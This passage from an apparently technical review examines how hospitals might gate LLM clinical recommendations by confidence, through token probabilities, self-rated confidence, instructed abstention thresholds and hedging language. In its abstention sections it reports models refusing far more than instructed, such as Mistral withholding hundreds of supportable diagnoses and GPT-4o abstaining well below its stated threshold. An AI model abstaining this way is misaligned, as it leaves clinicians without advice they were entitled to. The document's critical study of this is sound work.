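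*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 models had worked one day and failed the next. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that the behaviour was intended and that models in the 3 series no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google Cloud (2026) has scheduled the Gemini 2.5 models for retirement on 16 October 2026.

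A gate can therefore lose its score through a routine upgrade. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one team said it had to drop log probabilities when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked other developers how they were scoring confidence instead. The loss may also go unnoticed, since Anthropic's compatibility layer returns an empty field and no error. If the score is missing, a gate should flag or suppress the recommendation and never show it without a flag.

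Hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own computers don't face this problem. They can read every logit, fix the temperature and keep the same version for as long as they like. They still have to establish that the scores help predict whether the model's recommendations are correct for their own patients.

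## Asking the model how sure it is, or letting it abstain

A hospital that cannot get token probabilities from its model can still ask the model how sure it is. Any chat model can answer, and a clinician can understand the reply without knowing how token probabilities work.

There are two ways to use the model's own judgement. In the first, the model gives a recommendation and rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and the gate compares that rating with cut-offs held outside the model. In the second, the instructions contain the cut-off ("answer only if you are more than 85% sure"), and the model answers or abstains.

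If the hospital stores a confidence score with each recommendation, it can later compare the scores with outcomes, correct them, and try a different cut-off on last month's cases. Instructing the model to abstain below a threshold leaves the hospital with only answers and refusals, so it must run every case again to try another threshold. Nobody can check how many of the withheld recommendations were good, because the model never wrote them.

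### The wording and timing of the request

A model's stated confidence depends a good deal on how the builder asks for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, used two separate messages. In the first, they told the model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to explain its answer and choose an option. In the second, they repeated the question and the model's answer, and asked only for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The wording is slightly awkward because it asks the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where a high number means certainty.

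Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked the model to give its answer and a percentage for each of the four options at the same time. The percentages had to add up to 100.

GPT-4o was overconfident when Bentegeac and colleagues asked it for a single confidence rating, and like their other models it nearly always gave a number above 80. It was underconfident when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100 points among four options, with a mean confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Dividing the points probably lowers the top number, but the two teams also used different questions, which may explain part of the difference. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.85, it would probably show most of GPT-4o's answers with the first wording and few with the second.

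The model can also rate its confidence before it answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) describes a method in which the model first lists the pieces of information it would need to answer the question, then gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. It answers only if the average reaches an external cut-off. Because these ratings concern the question rather than a particular answer, they cannot reflect a mistake the model makes while answering.

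Şenol tried the method with eleven models on 817 non-clinical multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 barely made the gate stricter. Coverage fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%, evidently because most of the averages were above 0.80. At a cut-off of 0.90, coverage fell to 87.6%.

At 0.90, the models gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the questions, compared with 13.1% when they reasoned step by step and had to answer. But the share of questions they answered correctly also fell, from 86.9% to about 79%. The models lost about two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. That may be a good trade in medicine, but accuracy on the answered questions alone (89.7%) doesn't show it.

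### Six newer models in twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues provide the best recent figures on stated confidence in medicine. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and asked six models all 2,000. They calculated each model's expected calibration error (ECE) in each specialty. The table gives the averages across specialties.

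| Model | Correct | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models weren't always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, had about twice the calibration error of GPT-5. As Boie and colleagues point out, each developer's model may use the 0 to 100 scale differently, so some of the differences in calibration could come from how the models express confidence.

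Calibration varied even more between specialties than between models. The mean ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. If they were equally overconfident at every score, a score of 0.90 in social and preventive medicine would correspond to an accuracy of about 76%, well below the 85% that a 0.85 cut-off for showing recommendations seems to imply.

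Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training data and have clearer right answers. They did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so this explanation is a guess. The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still show a gap of two or three percentage points by chance, and splitting the answers into bands makes the gap larger. Some of the 0.041 is therefore probably noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.141.

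The paper's claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten is too strong. It is true of a model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. But a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, even though it is never confidently wrong.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

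As with the sepsis scores that stayed near 0.33, a low ECE does not mean that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones.

Suppose the model in the worked example had given all 1,000 of its recommendations a confidence score of 79. It is right 790 times, so its ECE would be zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and the gate would flag all 1,000 recommendations. No other cut-off would help, because any cut-off would flag either all of the recommendations or none.

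The published figures don't rule out the possibility that the newer models gave nearly every answer the same rating. If GPT-5 had rated every answer 97, its mean ECE would have been about 0.06, which is what Boie and colleagues measured. GPT-5 probably did vary its ratings, but the paper's main results include only accuracy and calibration error, not AUROC. The team has promised to release its data, which would let anyone calculate the AUROC.

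Omar and colleagues tested more directly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They took 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Across the twelve models they tested, mean confidence was 76.1% on questions the models got right and 74.4% on those they got wrong.

According to the abstract, mean confidence differed between right and wrong answers by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper's table implies a slightly wider range, from 0.4 for Llama OpenBio to 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. In four of the twelve models, including GPT-3.5, mean confidence was higher on wrong answers. Weaker models also tended to be more confident overall. For example, Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time but had a mean confidence of about 76%.

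How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the gap between its mean on each group, relative to the spread of the scores. If a score were always 95 on right answers and 94 on wrong ones, a cut-off between the two would separate them perfectly. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, with standard deviations of 16 and 14. If the standard deviations describe individual answers and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC is about 0.60. A cut-off on such a score would withhold many right answers to catch a modest share of the wrong ones.

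Newer models may separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the models Omar and colleagues tested. The lower ECE that Boie and colleagues found does not establish this, because it could come from greater accuracy alone. A model that always gives a confidence rating of 97 becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but its ratings still don't help identify which answers are wrong.

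### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

The second approach leaves the decision to the model, which raises the question of when abstaining is the better choice. Under ordinary exam marking it never is. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring encourages models to bluff, and proposes telling the model the required confidence, t, and marking accordingly:

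- a correct answer earns 1 point;
- abstaining earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below t.

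With t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. At 90% the expected score is exactly 0, and at 80% it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

In the worked example, a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer makes only the top band worth answering. Its 380 correct and 20 wrong recommendations earn 380 − 180 = 200 points. The next band, with 170 correct and 30 wrong, would lose 100 points, and answering all 1,000 would lose 1,100 points.

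The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The recommendations in the second band have a mean score of 0.90, so a model that applied the rule to its own scores would answer many of them and lose an average of half a point on each. Overconfidence therefore causes the same problem in a model that can abstain as in an external gate.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks. They consider it impractical to match a benchmark's penalty to real harm, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A hospital has a particular application, so it can choose the threshold t based on the harm its own errors would cause.

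### What models do with an instructed threshold

A model may not follow a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options each. They first had GPT-4o answer every question and took its confidence from the token probabilities after temperature scaling. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

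The team then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only about five points higher than when it answered every question. Its token probabilities had ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so an external cut-off on those probabilities would probably have filtered answers much better.

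In the last part of the experiment, the prompt contained an explicit threshold, which the team varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model had to estimate silently the probability that its answer was correct, then answer if the estimate was above the threshold and abstain if it was below. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

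threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction exactly would reach this balance when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o reached it at a threshold of about 46%, so it abstained half the time on questions where it had confidence to spare.

The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. By the fitted formula, GPT-4o would abstain about three-quarters of the time when its confidence and the threshold were both 80%. Even at 95% confidence, it would abstain slightly more than half the time at that threshold. A hospital that wrote "80%" into its prompt would therefore get a gate that is far stricter than 80% and rather unpredictable from case to case.

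Some of the mismatch may come from how the team measured confidence, since the prompt asked for a silent estimate but the formula uses token probabilities. When the team separately asked the models to rate their answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the ratings correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4). Both measures helped predict when a model would abstain, but the ratings were worse than the token probabilities at identifying correct answers.

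The other models behaved differently. DeepSeek's abstentions depended about equally on its confidence and the threshold, as they should, while Qwen's depended more on confidence and Gemma's less. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The same threshold can produce very different coverage with a different model or a reworded prompt.

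The wording of the abstention option also affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took difficult published cases from the medical journal JAMA and replaced the right answer with an abstention option, leaving three wrong answers. GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it read "None of the Above", in 25% of cases when it read "I don't know", and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong answer. The phrases aren't quite equivalent, because "None of the Above" asserts that the other options are wrong, while the other two admit doubt. But a gate would treat all three as abstentions, so changing "None of the Above" to "I need assistance" would have more than halved the number it counted.

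Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to a list that already had "None of the Above" didn't help. GPT-5.2 chose the new option in fewer than 1% of cases, and on the JAMA cases it picked wrong answers slightly more often than it had without that option.

Developers may be able to train models to follow a stated confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Until a hospital knows that its own model has learned to follow a threshold, it is safer to ask the model for a confidence score and apply the cut-off outside the model, because the cut-off is then at least the one the hospital chose.

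### Too little information to diagnose

Although GPT-4o abstained too often on general knowledge, the more common mistake with incomplete clinical notes seems to be answering too readily. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a test called Safe-Psych from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. Each note has up to five parts, starting with the presenting symptoms, followed by the psychiatric history and examinations. Two psychiatrists independently decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, at which part it became sufficient. A third settled their disagreements.

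Nine models then read the complete notes, with instructions to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. Most diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists had judged the evidence insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of these cases, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

Mistral's frequent abstention would be a serious drawback in a clinic. Only 9% of the 1,048 notes, or about 94, lacked sufficient information. Mistral abstained on nearly 60% of the other 954, which means withholding more than 500 diagnoses that the notes could support in order to avoid at most 94 unsupported ones.

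The small number of insufficient cases also makes the 60% figure less certain. The two psychiatrists disagreed about sufficiency in about 10% of the notes, so experts don't always agree on when the models should have abstained. Anonymisation had removed details that the original clinicians could see. The test also can't distinguish a model that failed to detect missing information from one that detected it but didn't follow the instruction to abstain.

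In another version of the test, the models received the notes one part at a time. When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 requested more information after the first part in about a quarter of the cases where it should have, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 10%. The models made most diagnoses too early, and these were less accurate than the ones they made once they had sufficient evidence. Telling the models they could ask or abstain reduced premature diagnoses but also led them to miss many diagnoses altogether.

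### Asking for what is missing

Withholding advice is a poor response to missing information. Suppose the model is unsure about nitrofurantoin because the record contains no measure of kidney function. If the gate suppresses the recommendation, the clinician learns nothing and may prescribe the drug without checking. If the system requested the kidney result instead, the clinician would know what was missing, and the model could then make a better recommendation. When the model is unsure because the case is unusual or the evidence conflicts, no single test result will settle the question, and the clinician needs to take over.

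Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, distinguish between a model deciding, asking for one more piece of information, and deferring to a clinician. A simple choice between answering and abstaining combines the last two. A single confidence score has the same limitation, because a score of 0.40 can mean that a test result is missing or that the model doesn't know the subject, and the gate suppresses the recommendation either way. The model could name any missing information alongside its score, and the gate could show that request to the clinician even when it withholds the recommendation.

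Some design proposals build in such requests. *Beyond overconfidence* sets out the BODHI (Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble and Inquiring) framework, which calls for systems that separate confident predictions from uncertain ones, defer when appropriate and seek more information when a diagnosis is ambiguous. Its triggers for deferring or seeking information vary with the complexity of the case. In *AI's new prescription*, Shryock (2026) describes a similar framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If a system's confidence exceeds what the available evidence supports, it is meant to pause and request specific tests or recommend a specialist. The article says the team is introducing the framework to clinicians at a hospital group in Massachusetts, but reports no results from testing it.

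Yang and Wu tested whether asking helps. They created 200 situations from 50 patients in DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated diagnostic cases, by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each patient. They did not tell the models how much was hidden. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each chose whether to decide, ask or defer. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three did not all make the same choice.

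Qwen requested more information most often. It did so in 80% of cases when given only a quarter of the evidence, and still did so in 50% when given all of it. With all the evidence, Gemini requested more in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%.

When there was something to ask, Qwen chose one question from a list and received the answer. Yang and Wu compared this with revealing a random item from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of 105 situations after its chosen question and in 57% after a random item. It gave a correct diagnosis in 44% and 38% of situations, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the diagnoses it made, 65% were correct after a chosen question and 67% after a random item. Letting Qwen choose the question may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but there's little sign that it made the diagnoses more reliable.

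The three-way choice was also not clearly better than a plain choice between deciding and abstaining. With the plain choice, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones in the 200 situations. When it could also ask, it diagnosed correctly or deferred in 14 of the 32 situations it had got wrong, but it no longer gave the correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 it had got right. It also made new errors in other situations, so its overall rate of wrong diagnoses was almost unchanged.

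These cases are artificial, and the last two comparisons tested only Qwen. Clinicians can also answer questions that the model did not take from a list, or tell it that a result is unavailable. For now, the main reason for the model to ask is that a clinician can act on "kidney function is missing" but not on a blank screen.

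## Reading hedging language as a sign of doubt

Language models sometimes hedge without being asked how sure they are. "This is probably a bladder infection" and "this is a bladder infection" point to the same treatment, but the first sounds less sure. If models hedged mainly when they were likely to be wrong, a gate could score confidence from the wording alone, without token probabilities or a request for a numerical rating. A hospital could also score answers it had already stored.

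Tests of unprompted hedging have mostly found that it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. One likely reason is that "may" and "possibly" have several uses in medicine, only one of which is to admit that the writer could be wrong.

### Turning words into a score

The easiest way to find hedges is with a word list. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged two published lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers marked 386 of them as making a text less certain ("maybe"), 46 as making it more certain ("definitely") and 104 as neutral. A program then searches each document for the terms and adds up the marks.

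A word list is easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for context. "Or" expresses doubt in "pneumonia or heart failure" but not in "take with food or milk". This matters in practice because "or" and "if" appear in eight of the ten most common word swaps that Zhou and colleagues found when clinicians edited notes.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two human raters labelled each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") or assertive ("definitely"). They counted a plain statement with no such wording as qualified. Their agreement was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they agreed on every answer after rereading the definitions and scoring everything again. The final labels still depend on a debatable rule that puts "likely" on the same level as a plain statement.

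A second model can also label how confident a sentence sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four large models write sentences at five levels of confidence, paid people to rate 10,000 of them for confidence from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when the team asked GPT-5 for a rating. The small model also runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost.

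That accuracy is somewhat inflated because the test sentences are ones on which people largely agreed. The team kept only ratings close to the average for each level, 12,762 of the 50,000 collected. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". With the worked example's cut-offs, a gate would suppress a recommendation at 30% and flag it at 70%.

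The software must then convert the label to a number. Tao and colleagues used five evenly spaced values to train one version of their small model. The invented sentences below illustrate these values, and the outcomes use the same cut-offs.

| Wording | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Nitrofurantoin is the best choice." | 1.00 | Show |
| "Nitrofurantoin is likely the best choice." | 0.75 | Flag |
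| "My best guess is nitrofurantoin." | 0.50 | Flag |
| "I'm not sure, but it could be nitrofurantoin." | 0.25 | Suppress |
| "I can't say which drug is best." | 0 | Suppress |

A gate based on hedging language gives the highest confidence score to a sentence with no hedge. It therefore lets through every error that the model states plainly, and it would let through every answer from a model that never hedged.

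### Three uses of a hedge

Suppose a model's advice about the woman with the bladder infection contains these three sentences:

- "I think the usual dose is 100 mg twice daily." The usual dose is in any reference book, so the hedge expresses the model's own doubt.
- "Her symptoms are probably due to a bladder infection, but a kidney infection is possible until we have examined her." This is real medical uncertainty. A specialist with the same information would hedge too, and a flat diagnosis would be less accurate.
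- "Patients should consult a healthcare professional before taking any antibiotic." This is habitual caution. The model might add it to any answer about antibiotics, right or wrong.

A gate should lower its score only for the first sentence. Word lists can't make this distinction because the same words occur in all three uses. A human or a second model could try to make it by asking whether an expert who had read the same record would also have hedged, but this requires medical knowledge as well as a sense of tone.

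Much of the hedging in medicine is deliberate. Radiologists, for example, hedge because the referring doctor needs to know that an X-ray has not settled the question. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists expressed doubt about 2,066 of 14,049 findings. Their most common hedges were "or", "likely" and "may".

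Rabaey and colleagues wanted to turn each hedge into a probability. Earlier researchers had asked experts to rate phrases directly, but the experts disagreed too much. Context also changes a phrase's meaning, since "probably pneumonia" is weaker than "probably pneumonia given patient history". So the team had four language models compare pairs of sentences, with the name of the finding hidden, and pick the one that sounded more certain that the finding was present. The team used an algorithm that ranks players in competitive games to rank 42 phrases from these comparisons, from "less likely" up to "most likely", and then converted positions in the ranking to probabilities. Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average, ranging from 66% for a general practitioner to 86% for an internist.

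A gate could not use these probabilities as confidence scores, because they estimate the chance that the patient has the finding, not the chance that the statement is correct. "Pneumonia is unlikely" gets a low number on the radiology scale, yet the radiologist may have strong evidence for it. A gate that treated the low number as low confidence would suppress a useful negative result.

### How often wrong answers contain a hedge

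Sadi and colleagues tested whether hedged answers are more often wrong. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Of the questions, 28 came from a test of clinical knowledge and the rest covered general knowledge, geography, common misconceptions and law. Each model answered two versions of every question, the full one and one without the detail that identified its subject. For example, one question named the chief Geronimo, and its shortened version asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers counted replies that only asked for clarification as abstentions.

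The published percentages imply the following counts for the 1,169 answers that the models attempted.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Suppressing every hedged answer would therefore remove about a quarter of the errors and about a ninth of the correct answers. The error rate would fall from 44.3% of all answers to 40.2% of those remaining.

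The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal follows directly from these two percentages. It is

(1 + share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2,

which gives (1 + 0.247 − 0.111) / 2, or about 0.57. Using all three levels of wording, Sadi and colleagues obtained 0.56.

If the invented antibiotic model hedged at the same rates, a gate that suppressed every hedged recommendation would catch 52 of its 210 errors but also suppress 88 of its 790 correct recommendations. The original suppress cut-off catches 56 errors and suppresses only 24 correct recommendations. Suppressing 140 recommendations at random would catch about 29 errors, so hedging is somewhat informative about errors, but not enough to justify suppressing advice.

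Hedges might still justify a warning. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a clinician has some reason to check hedged answers first. The risk is that clinicians will take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

The combined figures include both complete questions and deliberately incomplete ones, but the result is much the same for the complete questions alone. On those, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones. On the incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers and 16.4% of their right ones. To answer an incomplete question such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", a model has to guess which chief is meant, but only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

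Several features of the test limit what a hospital can conclude from it. The instructions called for accurate and concise answers, and concision may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The hedging figures cover all subjects together, and the 28 clinical questions would be too few for a firm result on their own. The share of wrong answers left unhedged also differed between models, at 61% for Gemma 4 31B and 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

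Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, found even less of a relationship between hedging and errors in a technical area of medicine. The benchmark has 1,365 questions on the physics of magnetic resonance imaging and the operation of GE scanners. Four models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered all of them in their own words, and another model, Grok, marked the 5,460 answers. The three commercial models were right about 60% of the time and Llama 37%, so there were plenty of errors to predict. In an appendix, Radau reports that hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.50 for every model.

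Radau concludes that verbal uncertainty is not a usable signal for finding unreliable answers, but a brief, unplanned analysis is weak support for that conclusion. The appendix does not explain how the hedges were scored or how often the models hedged. The frequency matters because an AUROC near 0.50 shows only that hedging doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones overall, and a hedge could still be informative when one appears. If 2% of wrong answers and none of the right ones contained a hedge, every hedged answer would be wrong, but the AUROC would be only 0.51.

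Grok's marking also adds some noise. A human checked 136 of Claude Sonnet's answers and disagreed with Grok on 14, including 13 acceptable answers that Grok had marked wrong. The instructions may also have removed some hedges. Models had occasionally declined to answer GE questions because they didn't know which scanner was meant, so Radau told them to assume a particular one.

### A safety score that gives points for hedging

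One medical study seems to provide evidence to the contrary. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested three open models on 300 questions like those anxious parents ask about a sick child. Half came from a collection of real exchanges between patients and physicians, and another model wrote the rest. A program scored each response for safety from 0 to 15. The number of hedging phrases correlated with the safety score at r = 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zolfaghari calls hedging a robust safety signal.

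The safety score is made up as follows:

- 3 points for giving no definitive diagnosis;
- 5 points for referring the parent to a medical professional;
- up to 3 points for hedging phrases;
- 2 points for urgent wording, such as "911";
- 2 points for giving no specific dose or treatment instructions.

Hedging phrases add points to a response's score, so hedging is part of the score it is supposed to predict. Responses with two or more hedging phrases averaged 12.1 points, 2.3 more than the average of 9.8 for the others. Two phrases add two points by themselves, which accounts for most of the gap. Some phrases also count twice. For example, "should consult" is on the list of hedges, and "consult" is one of the words that add the five points for referral.

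The instructions also overlapped with the score. They required the models never to diagnose or prescribe, to always recommend a paediatrician, and to use words such as "could be" and "possibly". A response that followed the instructions would score well for that reason alone.

The examples of counted hedges are mostly disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor" and "cannot diagnose", which reflect habitual caution. The program found only about 96 hedging phrases in 900 responses, although the models were instructed to hedge. It also found no urgent wording, which is surprising because the instructions mentioned calling 911. Both results suggest that the keyword rules missed many relevant phrases.

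Part of the finding holds despite these objections. Responses with two or more hedging phrases never contained a definitive diagnosis, while 9% of the others did. That comparison doesn't depend on the points awarded for hedging. But there were only about 96 hedging phrases in total, so at most about 50 responses can have contained two or more. Mistral-7B, the model that hedged most, also gave definitive diagnoses most often (13%, compared with 6% and 8% for the other two).

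The larger difficulty is that the score does not measure whether the medical content is correct. Under the published rules, a model would earn 12 of the 15 points for answering "This could be a mild virus. I cannot diagnose your child, so you should consult a paediatrician", even if the child had meningitis. A model that wrote "this sounds like a febrile seizure" lost points for giving a diagnosis, although Zolfaghari accepts that such statements were technically accurate.

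Cautious wording makes sense for a chatbot that talks to parents, who can't easily check a diagnosis and may act on it alone. In a clinic, the reader is already the professional a parent should consult, so advice to see a doctor is useless. A confidence gate needs a signal of whether the diagnosis is right.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if the model used words oddly. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a hospital could assign "perhaps" a score of 0.90. This works only if the model uses the word the same way across tasks.

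Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question K more times and counting the answers that contradicted the sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / K).

If 3 of 10 further answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.7. A phrase's value is the average confidence of all the sentences in which the model used it. This measures how consistently the model answers, so a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently still gets high confidence.

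Within one set of questions, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. Liu and Cohan worked out a value for each phrase from one part of the set and used those values to predict the confidence of sentences in another part. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the phrase values came from a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An error of 0.26 is large for a gate whose two cut-offs are 0.35 apart.

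In several models, the confidence a hedging phrase signaled also tended to rise with the model's accuracy on the task. "Likely" therefore goes with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, and a score based on the word alone does not reflect that difference.

For most models, the ranking of the phrases by confidence appeared more stable across sets of questions, but much of that stability came from Liu and Cohan's decision to count the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between sets of questions was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So for these models the dependable distinction is between hedging and not hedging, and a five-level scale like the one in the table above would be more precise than the phrases justify.

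Models also have trouble choosing a phrase when they are given the probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, each consisting of 100 probabilities. Some prompts presented these as predictions of cancer or of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction to a drug. The models chose one of seven phrases to describe the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven to describe how certain the prediction was.

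The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input twice. But their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing certainty. Their choices also varied with the setting, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations. Giving the models the summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, made them less sensitive to the setting but did not fix the wording. Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them. A hospital that already has a probability can avoid the problem by using a fixed table, rather than a model, to convert it to a phrase.

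### Prompting and training models to hedge

A model that hedges poorly by default may have no usable information about its own errors, or it may have some and not put it into words. Tao and colleagues investigated this by asking factual questions with two prompts, one that only asked the question and one that also told the model to hedge when it was uncertain. The table gives AUROCs on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, with numerical self-ratings for comparison.

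| Model | Default hedging | Told to hedge | Numerical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Adding one instruction turned Claude Sonnet 4's hedging from a weak signal of doubt into a fairly good one, far more informative than its numerical ratings. The instruction hardly helped with GPT-5, whose numerical ratings were more informative than its hedging. A hospital therefore can't assume that either method suits its model and would have to test both on its own questions.

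These AUROCs include refusals, which the team scored as zero confidence. Some of the separation may therefore come from refusals rather than from any difference between hedges such as "probably" and "perhaps". The questions were not medical, so it is also unclear how the instruction would work where an expert would hedge anyway. A model told to hedge when uncertain might add "possibly" to a diagnosis that really is uncertain but state a wrong dose plainly.

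Training can teach a model to hedge without an instruction. Tao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They had it answer each of 200 questions ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They converted each result into one of five confidence levels, paired the question with sentences that larger models had written at that level, and trained Qwen on 8,000 of these pairs.

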